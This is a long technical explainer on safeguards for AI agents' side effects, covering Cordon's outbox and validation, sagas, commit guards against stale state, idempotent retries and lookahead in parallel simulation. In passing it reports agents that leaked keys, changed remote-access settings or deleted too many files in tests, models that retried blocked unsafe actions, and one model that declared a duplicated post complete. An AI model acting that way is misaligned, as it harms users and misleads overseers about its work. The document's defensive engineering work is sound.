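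After a restart, a language-model agent must reuse the saved request. If it writes a new one, the request may get a new number, and the bank can't recognise it as a repeat. Some recipients don't check for repeats. Most email systems, for instance, will deliver the same message twice. The designer then has to decide whether a duplicate or a missing message would do more harm.

### How Cordon holds back effects

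Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, apply this order of events to whole tasks. Their system, Cordon, sits between the agent and its tools and treats each task as a transaction with three phases:

1. **Prepare.** Cordon makes file changes in a shadow copy, which the agent sees as if it were the real folder. It puts messages and other external actions in a queue called the outbox. It also records which earlier results each change or message is based on.
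2. **Validate.** Cordon checks all the changes and queued actions together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's rules.
3. **Commit or abort.** If everything passes, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and releases the queued actions. Otherwise it discards the shadow copy and cancels the queue.

Checking all the steps together can expose problems that no single step reveals. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a password-like key, summarises the log and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is normal for the task, but the message could reveal the key. Cordon's records connect the message to the log, so Cordon can hold the message back even if the key no longer appears in its original form.

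Cordon also checks what commands do rather than how they look. It copies the working folder, adds any pending changes, runs the command in the copy and lists the files that changed. In one test, a routine-looking helper command edited settings for remote access. In another, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but exceeded the limit on deletions, which works as a cap on unconfirmed effects. Cordon blocked both commands before they reached the real files.

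How Cordon recovers from a crash depends on how far the transaction had got. If no command had run, Cordon cancels the transaction. If a command had run partway, a person has to review it, because Cordon can't determine what the command completed. If the crash came during the commit, Cordon compares the files with a saved list of intended changes, then finishes or reverses the commit. It doesn't resend an external action unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

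The file changes can take effect as a unit, but several external actions can't. One message may arrive while the next fails. Holding actions back also keeps the agent from seeing the replies. An agent that needs a flight's confirmed arrival time to book a hotel can't leave the flight booking in the outbox until the end of the task. Cordon also can't undo changes made through tools it doesn't control, so it either blocks those tools or records their use.

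### Tests of Cordon

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that led towards harmful effects, such as changing sensitive settings, leaking a secret or deleting many files. An ordinary agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45 before the harm occurred. Simplified versions of existing defences, such as filters on outgoing messages and checks on individual tool calls, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the damage was done.

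The perfect score mainly shows that Cordon enforces its rules in situations its designers had in mind, because the same researchers designed both the system and the test. They crossed nine types of defence with five types of risk, and Cordon's own rules helped define what counted as a violation. An unfamiliar kind of mistake might not break any of those rules.

The comparison also favours Cordon. The researchers apparently tested each existing defence only on the five workflows built around it, so the total of 14 combines separate results for nine defences. A careful operator would use several at once and might stop more. The researchers also wrote their own versions of these defences instead of testing finished products.

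To test rollback, the researchers scripted five failures and ran each three times. After each rollback, they checked whether the task could continue. They compared Cordon with commands from Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. The figures for time and leftover changes are medians.

| Method | Rollback alone | Failed step, rollback and check | Leftover changes | Task could continue |
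|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 22 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding the clean command removed most of them but didn't restore changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback was the fastest, but its whole sequence took longer because Cordon does more work in advance. These tests are good evidence that Git alone is an incomplete checkpoint, but they don't show that Cordon is better than a snapshot of the whole disk, which the table doesn't include.

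Cordon's speed depended on whether people approved its requests. The ordinary agent averaged 25.6 seconds per workflow. Cordon averaged 31.4 seconds if people approved every request and 23.6 seconds if they refused every request, because refusals ended the work early. Excluding the time spent waiting for approval, Cordon was about 25% to 28% faster than the ordinary agent.

That saving is weak evidence about everyday work, since all 45 workflows contained something to block. The share of time taken by Cordon's own processing may be a better guide, and it was 22% to 23% without approval waits. Large projects could be slower still, because the prototype copies the working folder for each command. Cordon didn't seem to interfere with legitimate tasks. On samples from two standard benchmarks without planted risks, the success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% with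 or without it on the other.

### Sagas and compensation

Some tasks have to commit effects along the way because later steps depend on the replies to earlier ones. In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for such long tasks. A saga divides the task into steps that commit separately and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

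Suppose an agent books a $400 flight and a $200 hotel room for a conference, then finds that the conference is full. It cancels the room for free and the flight for a $60 fee, so the traveller loses $60 instead of $600. Registering for the conference first would have avoided even that loss. It therefore makes sense to start with the steps most likely to fail and leave the hardest to undo until last.

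Compensation can itself fail, for example because the airline's website is down, so the system has to save its progress and keep trying. Each cancellation needs a unique number, just like a payment, so that a repeated request doesn't produce a second refund.

Even successful compensation can leave harm behind. Suppose an agent charges a customer $500 twice. The customer had $1,200 in the bank and now has $200, so a $600 rent payment fails and the landlord adds a $50 late fee. Three days later, the company refunds the extra $500. Its accounts balance again, but the customer still owes $50 and has a late payment on record. The company could also pay the fee, but only if it learns about it. Rolling back the company's database would have worked no better, because the harm is in the customer's account and the landlord's records.

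To compensate for a mistake, a company has to know which effects the mistake caused. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, proposes linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If a price list turned out to be wrong, a company that had sent 300 invoices could find the 12 based on that list and contact only those customers. Few systems are close to this. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey examined offered any kind of rollback.

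## Checking the state again at the moment of action

Compensation is often incomplete, so it is better to stop an action that is no longer justified. An agent may read everything correctly and still do harm because something changes between its last observation and its action. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault. A commit guard prevents it by checking, as the action takes effect, that the conditions the action relies on still hold.

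### How a correct observation becomes stale

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid on the screen where it takes effect. The screen can change while the model is still deciding what to do.

*One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) separates stale actions from bad decisions by running the same agent on the same task under three conditions. In the first, the screen freezes until the agent responds. In the second, the screen keeps changing, but the test accepts any action that was right for the original screen. In the third, the action must still be right when it arrives. In one task, a notification disappeared after 4 seconds, and the agent took 5.3 seconds to respond. The agent succeeded in every trial under the first two conditions and failed in every trial under the third, although it had identified the right target.

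Fresh information can help even if the agent gets no faster. In a task with a moving balloon, the response time stayed the same and only the screenshot used to position the click changed. When the balloon moved faster, clicks based on the original screenshot always missed, while clicks based on the latest one always hit.

### Why a second check still leaves an interval

Suppose other people change a record at random moments, once a minute on average, and an agent takes 10 seconds between reading the record and writing to it. The chance of a change in between is about 15%. If the agent reads the record again 0.1 seconds before writing, the chance of an unnoticed change falls to about 0.17%. Over 1,000 actions, that would mean one or two unnoticed changes instead of about 150.

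To close the interval completely, the system that holds the record has to check and write in one step. Databases offer conditional writes for this, such as "mark this order as refunded if it is not already refunded". If the condition is false, the database leaves the record unchanged and reports this. A lease can also close the interval by keeping others from changing the record while the agent checks and writes.

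File systems don't normally have a command that deletes a file only if its contents match a checksum. The archiving agent could instead move the original reports to a folder that only it can open, compare them with the copies, and then delete them. Colleagues could no longer open the reports after the move, but a program that already had one open might still be able to change it, so the agent should check for open files between the move and the comparison.

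### What a guard should compare

A guard can block an action after any change, or only after a change that matters. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares these options using a test system called ShiftGuard. In the paper's main example, an agent wants to promote a snapshot, a saved set of data that has to pass validation before use. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed, that nobody has promoted it yet, that policy allows the promotion, and that the record is at version 17. The version number goes up whenever somebody changes the record.

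| Change before the promotion | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The validation result becomes "failed", and the version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit field changes, and the version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A program writes a monitoring note elsewhere, and the version stays at 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. The any-change guard compares a counter for the whole system, and the version guard compares the version of this one record. The condition guard checks only the facts that the promotion depends on. AOSPEC matches file versions, which works like a version guard.

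### The PostgreSQL experiment

Zheng and colleagues used 16 operations, such as restarting jobs and granting access, in the database PostgreSQL. A script proposed the correct action each time, and another program made its change between the check and the write. They tested each method on 3,520 decisions. In 1,600 of them the change made the action unsafe, in 1,600 it was harmless, and in 320 nothing changed.

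| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check, then separate write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Any-change guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The separate check did no better than no check because the test placed every change just after the check. When other programs made changes at random times, the separate check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. In that test, the check and the write together usually took less than a millisecond. If an agent reads the state and then calls a language model to decide whether to proceed, the interval between reading and writing lasts seconds.

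The 80% figure depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose, since 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes were to the record itself. Where most changes are to other records, a version guard would block far fewer harmless changes. In the tests with random timing, the share of attempts the guard blocked needlessly rose from 4.8% to 45.5% as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%.

A guard that blocked every unsafe action and allowed every safe one could reach at most 74.4% safe completion here. In 900 of the 1,600 unsafe cases, blocking the action was right but left the task undone. The other 700 counted as complete because the record still ended in a valid final state, for example when another program had already done the work.

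### Conditions nobody wrote down

A condition guard checks only the conditions someone has given it. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that their declared conditions didn't cover:

- The approval for a new access right had expired.
- Someone had already promoted a newer snapshot.
- Another program had started replacing the same login credential.
- A new job had started using a file that the agent was about to delete.
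- The computing quota had run out before the agent could add more workers.

The condition guard missed all five in every trial. The version and any-change guards blocked the first three, which changed the record itself. They missed the last two, which changed other tables that neither the version number nor the test's system-wide counter covered.

A version guard therefore gives some protection against conditions the designer forgot, but it also blocks more actions needlessly. It is usually worth using for an irreversible action on a record that rarely changes. If the version has changed, the system can also check again instead of giving up.

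*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called ATR. It records which conditions each pending action depends on and rechecks only those that a change affects. Suppose an agent proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100, then waits for approval. If the limit falls to £90, the refund can still go ahead. If it falls to £50, or another worker has already paid the refund, ATR blocks the action. If someone corrects the record to show that the product wasn't defective, the agent has to plan again.

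Developers still have to write these conditions and record what each decision depends on. When the researchers randomly removed the one link that mattered from 1%, 5% or 10% of unsafe cases, ATR released the wrong action in 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of all unsafe cases, respectively.

The final check must also cover every record that the conditions depend on. In one of Lyu and colleagues' tests, the refund policy changed just after ATR had checked it. A guard on the order record alone let through all 100 refunds, while a guard on both the order and the policy rejected all 100. The test repeated a single scenario, so it doesn't measure how common the fault is.

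Adding a missing condition may not be enough if the condition concerns another table. Zheng and colleagues changed the delete command so that it first looked for jobs using the file. This worked if the database had already saved the other job's entry. If another program was still adding the entry when the deletion began, the database could check an older view of the data, and the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials. The problem disappeared when both programs had to lock the file's record before checking or changing anything. Locking raised the median deletion time only from 2.1 to 2.3 milliseconds, but every program that can add an entry has to lock the record first.

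### Why the runtime should supply the version number

A version guard is only as reliable as the version number it compares. Zheng and colleagues also replayed 3,456 actions proposed by three small language models. Each proposal included an expected version number for the record, supplied by the model. When the guard used the model's number, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions. None got through when it used the number recorded by the runtime, the software that runs the agent's tools.

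Suppose the snapshot is at version 17, but the model writes 18 by mistake. The validation result then changes to "failed", which raises the version to 18. The two numbers now match, so the guard allows the promotion. Phi-4-mini, which wrote the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, caused nearly all of the unsafe writes. Stronger models may copy numbers more reliably, but the runtime already has the correct version number, so it doesn't need to depend on the model's copy.

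An agent may also retry a blocked action. The researchers tested this with four small models, in cases where no retry was safe. When the message about the block indicated only a version change and included a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried after 48.2% of blocks. When the message included the current state instead of that copy, the rate was 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the message also indicated that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition.

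Such retries are particularly risky with a version guard. Once the agent has read the failed validation at version 18, a retry based on version 18 passes the guard. The guard checks only that nothing has changed since the last read, so a separate check is needed to confirm that the action is still justified.

### TOCTOU-Bench: agents that read and then act

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how often agents plan to read something and later act as if it were unchanged. They built TOCTOU-Bench from 66 existing test tasks involving banking, travel, messages and office work. They examined the correct sequence of tool calls for each task by hand and labelled 56 tasks as vulnerable, meaning that a change between two calls could cause an error, not that an error was observed.

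The researchers tried three defences with GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the sequence of tool calls** detected 25% of vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own sequences and 14% in those the agent planned. The monitor used only descriptions of the tools, without the user's request.
- **Combining two tools into one** cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks.

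With all three defences, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% (about eight runs) to 8% (about five). The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which make up 83% of the tasks. The 12% may count only cases that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

The combined tools that Lilienthal and Hong call "atomic" still leave an interval of 0.07 seconds between the two calls, during which someone else can make a change. A combined tool also removes the model's chance to consider what the first call returned before the second one runs. If the second call should depend on that result, the tool has to contain the rule for deciding.

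### Web pages that change while an agent plans

Browser agents face the same fault on ordinary websites. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on five real websites and nine pages they had built. The pages changed in three ways. In some, the layout changed, for example when a pop-up covered the link the agent was about to click. In others, the data changed, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had checked that it was below $600. In the rest, a password or security test expired before the agent could submit it.

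All ten agents failed every case with changing data or an expiring step. Three avoided the layout errors because they selected items through the page's code rather than by screen position, so they could still select a link covered by a pop-up. Selecting through the code didn't help when a button stayed the same but the price beside it changed.

To prevent these errors, Jiang and colleagues added a monitor that records changes to the page while the agent plans. Just before the agent acts, the system checks this record. If the page has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. On one agent, this reduced the share of cases with an error from 100% to 0%, with ten runs per case. The method added less than 0.05 seconds per step. A prompt that told the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

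The monitor ignores some cosmetic changes but otherwise works much like an any-change guard, so a refreshed advert can stop a correct action. The 0% figure counts only errors, so an agent that never acted would also score 0%. In one task, the agent had to report Apple's current share price from a page that updated every few seconds. A reasoning step typically took 5 to 15 seconds, so the monitor probably cancelled most attempts. The monitor also can't help an agent enter a password before the password expires.

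About 0.13 seconds still passed between the final check and the action. In two stress tests of 1,000 runs each, a page change during that time caused an error in two runs of the first test and three of the second. Browsers have no general command that checks a page and clicks in one step. Jiang and colleagues propose adding one that would act only if a stated condition still held.

Sometimes the website's server can make the check instead. An investor who places a limit order sets the highest price they will pay, and the exchange won't fill the order above that price, so an agent that uses one doesn't need the price on its screen to be current.

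### When the action succeeds but the reply is lost

An agent can also have outdated information about its own actions. Suppose it sends a payment request, the bank makes the payment, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the request reached the bank, so it may pay twice if it tries again or leave the bill unpaid if it gives up.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested an agent that checks the state before retrying an action. The check can show that the action is complete, show that it isn't, or give an unclear answer. The agent retries only if the check shows that the action isn't complete.

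They compared it with an ordinary agent on two simulated tasks, with 25 runs per agent at each level of faults. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message. At the highest level of faults, 20% of its runs had a duplicate action, compared with 72% for the ordinary agent, and its success rate was 100%, compared with 64%. A run could evidently count as successful despite a duplicate. The comparison exaggerates the benefit because the researchers told the ordinary agent to retry without checking and to leave out request identifiers.

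In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, against 72% for the version that could retry. It also produced slightly fewer duplicates. Most of the benefit seems to come from the check, but the simulation was small.

Reading the state first doesn't always prevent a duplicate. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) records a run in which Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, tried to publish an announcement on a simulated LinkedIn account and received no response to its request. It listed the recent posts and published the announcement again. The first request took effect late, so the announcement appeared twice, and the model reported that it had completed the task. In another run, the model had given its request a unique identifier, so retrying without a check was safe.

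As with the payment numbers described earlier, this works only if the service recognises a repeated identifier. Some actions are safe to repeat without an identifier. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* lists the command that permanently shuts down a rented server as one of them.

As with version numbers, the runtime should keep the identifier. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid identifier and an extra one after a tool call had timed out. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid identifier in only 10 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labelled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 chose correctly every time, but a runtime that attaches the identifier itself doesn't depend on the model's choice.

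### A procedure for safe retries

The following procedure adds a check of the state to the saved, numbered request described earlier:

1. Before the first attempt, the runtime creates a unique identifier and saves it with the complete request.
2. If no reply arrives in time, the runtime reads the state before doing anything else. It looks for the whole effect, if possible by searching for the identifier.
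3. If the effect is complete, the runtime records success and doesn't retry.
4. If the effect is missing and the service recognises repeated identifiers, the runtime sends the saved request again with the same identifier, up to a set number of times.
5. If the state is unclear, the runtime waits and reads again. If it is still unclear after a set number of reads, the runtime stops and asks a person to investigate.

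If the service doesn't recognise identifiers, a missing effect isn't enough to justify a retry, because the first request may still take effect. The runtime should stop unless it has proof that the first request did not run and never will.

Software that recalculates the identifier for a retry may get a different one. Mansoor and colleagues derive the identifier from the agent, the action, its contents and the time period, so recalculating it in the next period gives a different result. Two genuine orders with the same contents in the same period would also share an identifier, so the service might ignore the second.

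An identifier prevents duplicates but doesn't check whether the action is still justified. If the first refund request never arrived and the limit has since fallen to £50, sending the same £80 request again would be wrong. The retry therefore also needs a commit guard. The reply to a repeated request isn't fresh evidence of the current state because, according to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, the service returns the same response as the first time, even if the state has changed since.

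When the runtime stops, it should record the outcome as "unknown". Mansoor and colleagues' published procedure returns "failure" once its attempts run out, even if the last check was inconclusive. Another part of the system could respond to that result by starting again with a new identifier, and make the payment twice.

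## What goes wrong when the lookahead is unknown

A commit guard protects one action at the moment it takes effect. How far a system may run ahead between such checks depends on its lookahead, the guaranteed minimum delay before new information can affect it. Often nobody knows how long that delay is. There may be no minimum, nobody may have worked it out, or the stated value may be too long. A cautious system slows down when its lookahead is missing or unknown. If the stated value is too long, the system runs faster but makes errors because it gets too far ahead.

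| Situation | What happens | Visible symptom | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead exists | New information can take effect at any moment, so a system that waits for a guarantee rarely gets one | Processes stand idle or stop altogether | Run ahead reversibly, or change the system to create a minimum delay |
| Lookahead exists, but nobody knows its value | The designer enters zero or a low guess | Many messages and little progress | Look for a cause that sets a minimum, and assume zero until then |
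| The stated lookahead is too long | The system finalises work that later information contradicts | Often none until the harm is done | Stop, withdraw the guarantee and recheck everything that relied on it |

### When there is no minimum delay

*Grid Checkpointing* lists features of a model that reduce lookahead. One event may interrupt another, an event may take effect after an arbitrarily short delay, or a message may depend on the sender's exact state when the message takes effect. A simulated emergency call centre could have all three, because a serious call can interrupt a minor one, a call can end after a second, and the choice of ambulance depends on which ones are free at that moment.

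If the earliest event could immediately affect every other event, a simulator that waits for guarantees has to handle events one at a time. According to *Parallel Simulation of Quantum Networks with Distributed Quantum State Management* (2021), the overhead of coordinating processes this way can make a parallel run slower than a sequential one.

Events with no delay also make it hard to tell when a moment in simulated time is over. An event at 10:00 may create another event at 10:00, which may create a third. *Unbiased Deterministic Total Ordering of Parallel Simulations with Simultaneous Events* (2021) points out that the simulator must process such an event to determine whether it will create another.

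Processes that wait for one another can stop completely. *Distributed Event-driven Simulation* (Overeinder, 2000) gives an example with three airports. Amsterdam waits for a message from Paris, Paris for one from London, and London for one from Amsterdam. Paris already has an event to handle at time 20, but London has guaranteed only that it will send nothing before time 10.

Null messages, which carry only a guarantee, break this deadlock if each airport has a minimum delay of 4 time units. Amsterdam can't receive anything before time 15, so it guarantees London that it will send nothing before 19. London then guarantees Paris that it will send nothing before 23, and Paris can handle its event at 20. As in the earlier example, this works only if at least one delay in the loop is above zero. *Grid Checkpointing* notes that null messages therefore can't handle a network of queues where a server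 may finish a job instantly.

A simulator can also let deadlocks happen and then break them. In one method that Overeinder describes, a message called a marker travels around all the links between processes. If it completes a full round in which no process has sent or received anything since the marker's previous visit, the simulation is deadlocked. The simulator can then safely handle the earliest pending event, which the marker has recorded, because no earlier event remains that could affect it. However, this method can't detect a deadlock among a few processes while others continue, because the marker keeps finding activity.

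The lack of a fixed minimum delay doesn't always force events into a single sequence. Kolakowska and Novotny (2018), in *Desynchronization and Speedup in an Asynchronous Conservative Parallel Update Protocol*, model processors arranged in a ring. Each one advances its clock by random amounts that can be arbitrarily small, and it may proceed only if neither neighbour's clock is behind its own. In the least favourable case, where each processor has to check both neighbours before every step, the probability that exactly p of L processors can proceed at once is

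P(p) = C(L − 1, 2p − 1)/2^(L − 2),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average number is (L + 1)/4, so in a ring of 100 processors about 25 work at any moment and 75 wait. That is still far better than one at a time, because a slow processor directly holds up only its two neighbours. But the model assumes that messages take no time, so a real system would do worse.

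A designer can sometimes create a minimum delay. For example, a shared folder could hold every edit in a visible queue for 30 seconds before applying it. If nobody can bypass the queue, an agent that finds it empty knows the files will not change for the next 30 seconds.

### When nobody has worked out the minimum delay

Null messages can prevent a deadlock but still leave a simulation extremely slow. In another of Overeinder's examples, a loop of waiting processes is at time 10 and the next real event is at time 100. If the guarantee rises by only 1 each time the null messages go around the loop, they have to go around 90 times. Three processes would send 270 null messages before the simulation reached that event.

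The number of rounds is the time to the next event divided by the total minimum delay around the loop. If the true total were 10 but the designer entered 1 to be cautious, the simulation would need 90 rounds instead of 9. An entry of 0.01 would require 9,000. The results would be correct in every case, so the only signs that the entry was too low would be heavy message traffic and clocks that barely move.

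Processes can reduce null-message traffic by sending these messages only when another process requests them, or by adding information that lets a process detect when it is waiting for itself, but neither method provides the missing lookahead value.

A lookahead that works well may also fail after a change to the model. *Grid Checkpointing* cites studies in which minor changes caused dramatic and sometimes catastrophic slowdowns in simulators that wait for guarantees. A designer should recalculate the minimum delays whenever the model gains a new connection or a faster type of event.

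### Why past delays don't establish a guarantee

A designer who can't calculate the minimum delay may try to measure it instead. Suppose the archiving agent has completed 200 runs, and a log records the time in each run between the agent's last check and a colleague's next edit to one of the reports. The shortest delay was 40 seconds, so the designer lets the agent delete the originals up to 40 seconds after its last check without checking again.

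Suppose that the delays in the first 200 runs and the next 200 are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, and that no two are equal. The shortest of the 400 delays is then equally likely to occur in any run, so there is a 50% chance that it occurs in the second 200. If it does, a colleague will make an edit within the supposedly safe 40 seconds at least once in those runs.

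In general, if a designer has observed n delays and the system will rely on their minimum m more times, the chance of at least one shorter delay is

m/(n + m).

The chance is 1/201, or about 0.5%, for a single further run after 200 observations, but it rises to 90% for 1,800 further runs. The designer would need 19,800 observations to bring the chance down to 1% for the next 200 runs.

A safety margin helps less than one might expect. If colleagues make edits at random, at a constant average rate, halving the limit to 20 seconds only reduces the chance of a delay shorter than the limit in the next 200 runs from one half to one third. Cutting the limit to 4 seconds still leaves a chance of about 9%. If something prevented edits for the first 30 seconds, a 20-second limit would be safe, but the designer would have to know about that mechanism already, because its existence couldn't be proved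 from the list of delays.

All these calculations assume that conditions stay the same. If colleagues edit twice as often before a deadline, the chance of breaking the 40-second limit in 200 runs rises from one half to two thirds. If the company installs a program that updates the reports within a second of each check, the old delays are irrelevant. The log may also be inaccurate. For example, a monitor that samples the folder once a minute can't measure a delay of 10 seconds.

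Measured delays are still useful for limiting reversible work, because if a delay is unusually short, the system only has to redo some of that work. A hard limit on irreversible work needs a mechanism that guarantees a minimum delay, such as a lease that the file server enforces.

### When the stated guarantee is false

A false guarantee is more dangerous than none because the system stops preparing for errors. Suppose a simulated depot is at 12:00, and the designer has stated that deliveries take at least two hours. The warehouse therefore processes a 13:30 event as final, saves no checkpoint and prints the results. The depot then sends an urgent delivery by motorcycle, which arrives at 13:00. The warehouse should have handled that delivery first, but it has no earlier state to restore.

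A simulator can detect some of these errors. *Virtual Time III* (Jefferson and Barnes, 2017) describes a design in which sending a message with less than the stated minimum delay is an error. With null messages, a message from a sender that isn't on the receiver's list also stops the simulation. These checks would expose the motorcycle delivery only when the depot sent it, and the warehouse might have finished its 13:30 event by then. The designer would have to correct the minimum delay and start again. Without the checks, the simulation might finish with plausible but wrong results.

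Outside a simulator, a false guarantee may produce no message to check, for example when a colleague's program bypasses the agent's lease. A long run without errors is therefore weak evidence that a guarantee is true. If someone discovers that it is false, the system should stop relying on it immediately. A person or program should also check every action that depended on it, because shortening the limit for future actions won't repair the earlier ones.

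Overstating the lookahead is worse than understating it. If the true minimum is two hours, stating one hour makes the system wait longer than necessary, but stating three can make it finalise the wrong result. A designer who is unsure should therefore choose the shorter value.

### Cascades and exhausted memory

A system without a known lookahead can run ahead and undo its mistakes, as Time Warp does, but this can also fail. *Fast Simulation of Multicomponent Dynamic Systems* notes that nobody had proved that Time Warp scales to large numbers of processors. It recommends methods without speculation wherever they also scale, because speculation always adds a lot of overhead.

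A rollback can cause further rollbacks in other processes. If each one causes b more on average, and b is below 1, a single late message leads to a total of about

1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b)

rollbacks. This is 2 if b is 0.5 and 10 if b is 0.9. If b is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the cascade spreads until there is no later work left to undo. Processes that run further ahead tend to raise b because they have sent more messages that they may need to cancel.

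A system that waits can leave processors idle, but during a cascade all of them may be busy while global virtual time (GVT), the limit before which everything is final, barely rises. A designer who monitors only processor use could mistake this for good performance.

Optimistic methods also usually need more memory because they store past states, as *Distributed Simulation for Digital Twins of Large-Scale Real-World DiffServ-Based Networks* (2024) notes. If 1,000 processes each keep 100 checkpoints of 1 megabyte, they use 100 gigabytes. One slow process can make all the others keep their checkpoints, because it holds GVT back.

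Jefferson (1990), in *Virtual Time II*, shows that deleting old data isn't always enough. In one example, a process has room for three messages and is already holding three, all for times after 48. A message for time 48 then arrives. The process needs to handle it before the others but has nowhere to store it. It can't delete any of the three it holds, because GVT can't pass 48 until the process has handled the new message.

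Jefferson's solution, the Cancelback Protocol, sends one of the later messages back to its sender. The sender rolls back to the time it sent the message and produces it again later. If there is still no room, the same thing can happen again. Jefferson calls this repeated work wasteful and leaves the problem for later research.

With this protocol, Time Warp can finish any simulation with no more memory than a sequential run needs. The proof assumes an idealised machine with shared memory and instant messages, and it does not cover speed. Jefferson adds that a parallel run typically needs several times as much memory as a sequential run to be faster. A simulation short of memory may therefore finish correctly but spend much of its time on rollbacks.

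Waiting for guarantees doesn't prevent memory shortages either. Jefferson constructs a simulation from n pairs of processes, in which each pair needs to store up to k messages, but at a different simulated time. A sequential run needs room for n + k − 1 messages because the pairs peak one after another. In a parallel run with null messages, they may all peak at once, so the simulator needs room for n(k − 1) + 1. With 100 pairs and k = 10, the parallel run needs room for 901 messages and the sequential run for 109.

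If the memory runs out, the processes can't free any, because they can't roll back. The proof covers only methods that let processes drift any distance apart in simulated time. A cap on that distance might prevent the problem.

### Unified Virtual Time

Many simulations have good lookahead in some places or at some times and none in others. Jefferson and Barnes propose Unified Virtual Time (UVT), in which each process handles events irreversibly as far as a guarantee reaches and reversibly after that, switching between the two automatically.

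Each process keeps three values. The first two are GVT and its own clock, which shows the time of its current or next event. The third is "conservative virtual time", or CVT, the time before which no further message can reach the process. Two conditions, or invariants, must always hold:

GVT ≤ clock and GVT ≤ CVT.

The switching rule is then:

- If clock < CVT, the process handles the event irreversibly. It saves no checkpoint and releases output at once.
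- If clock ≥ CVT, the process handles the event reversibly. It saves what it needs for a rollback and holds its output.

An event exactly at CVT counts as reversible because another message for the same time could still arrive. The table shows one process with events at 12, 14, 17, 19 and 27.

| Step | GVT | CVT | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process reaches the events at 12 and 14 | 10 | 15 | It handles both irreversibly |
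| It reaches the events at 17 and 19 | 10 | 15 | It handles both reversibly and holds the output |
| A null message raises CVT | 12 | 18 | The event at 17 becomes final, and its output goes out |
| A late message for time 18.5 arrives | 12 | 18 | The process rolls back, handles 18.5 and repeats 19, both reversibly |
| A new guarantee raises CVT again | 16 | 30 | The events at 18.5 and 19 become final, and the process handles 27 irreversibly |

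In ordinary Time Warp, the event at 17 would have to wait until GVT passed 17. UVT can commit it while GVT is still at 12 because the guarantee covers this particular process.

If no guarantee is available, CVT equals GVT and the process does everything reversibly. CVT then rises with GVT, so the simulation still makes progress. A UVT simulation runs correctly without lookahead, though lookahead can make it faster. Jefferson and Barnes therefore advise developers to get a model working without lookahead first and add guarantees later where speed matters.

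UVT also prevents a process from giving a guarantee based on work it may have to undo. If a process produces a null message while working reversibly, it holds the message until the work is final. The same precaution makes sense for AI agents. One agent shouldn't tell another that the reports are in the archive while it may still have to remove them.

Several methods can calculate CVT at the same time, and UVT uses the highest result. If one method guarantees that nothing will arrive before 15 and another guarantees that nothing will arrive before 18, UVT uses 18, which is more useful when both guarantees are correct. But if the 18 is wrong, UVT still uses it, even though the other method gave a safe value. Each additional method can therefore introduce irreversible errors.

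Jefferson and Barnes also suggest a third limit, TVT, on reversible work. A process would work irreversibly up to CVT, then reversibly up to TVT, and then pause, much as with the time windows described earlier.

In 2017, Jefferson and Barnes had not yet built a UVT simulator, so they had no measurements. *Virtual Time III, Part 1* (2022) proves that a UVT simulation always makes progress under fairly general conditions. *Virtual Time III, Part 2* (2022) works through two examples of fitting conservative methods into the design, and *Virtual Time III, Part 3* (2024) describes ways to set TVT. The abstracts of Parts 1 and 3 mention neither a working simulator nor any measured speed, so the case for UVT still seems to rest on theory.

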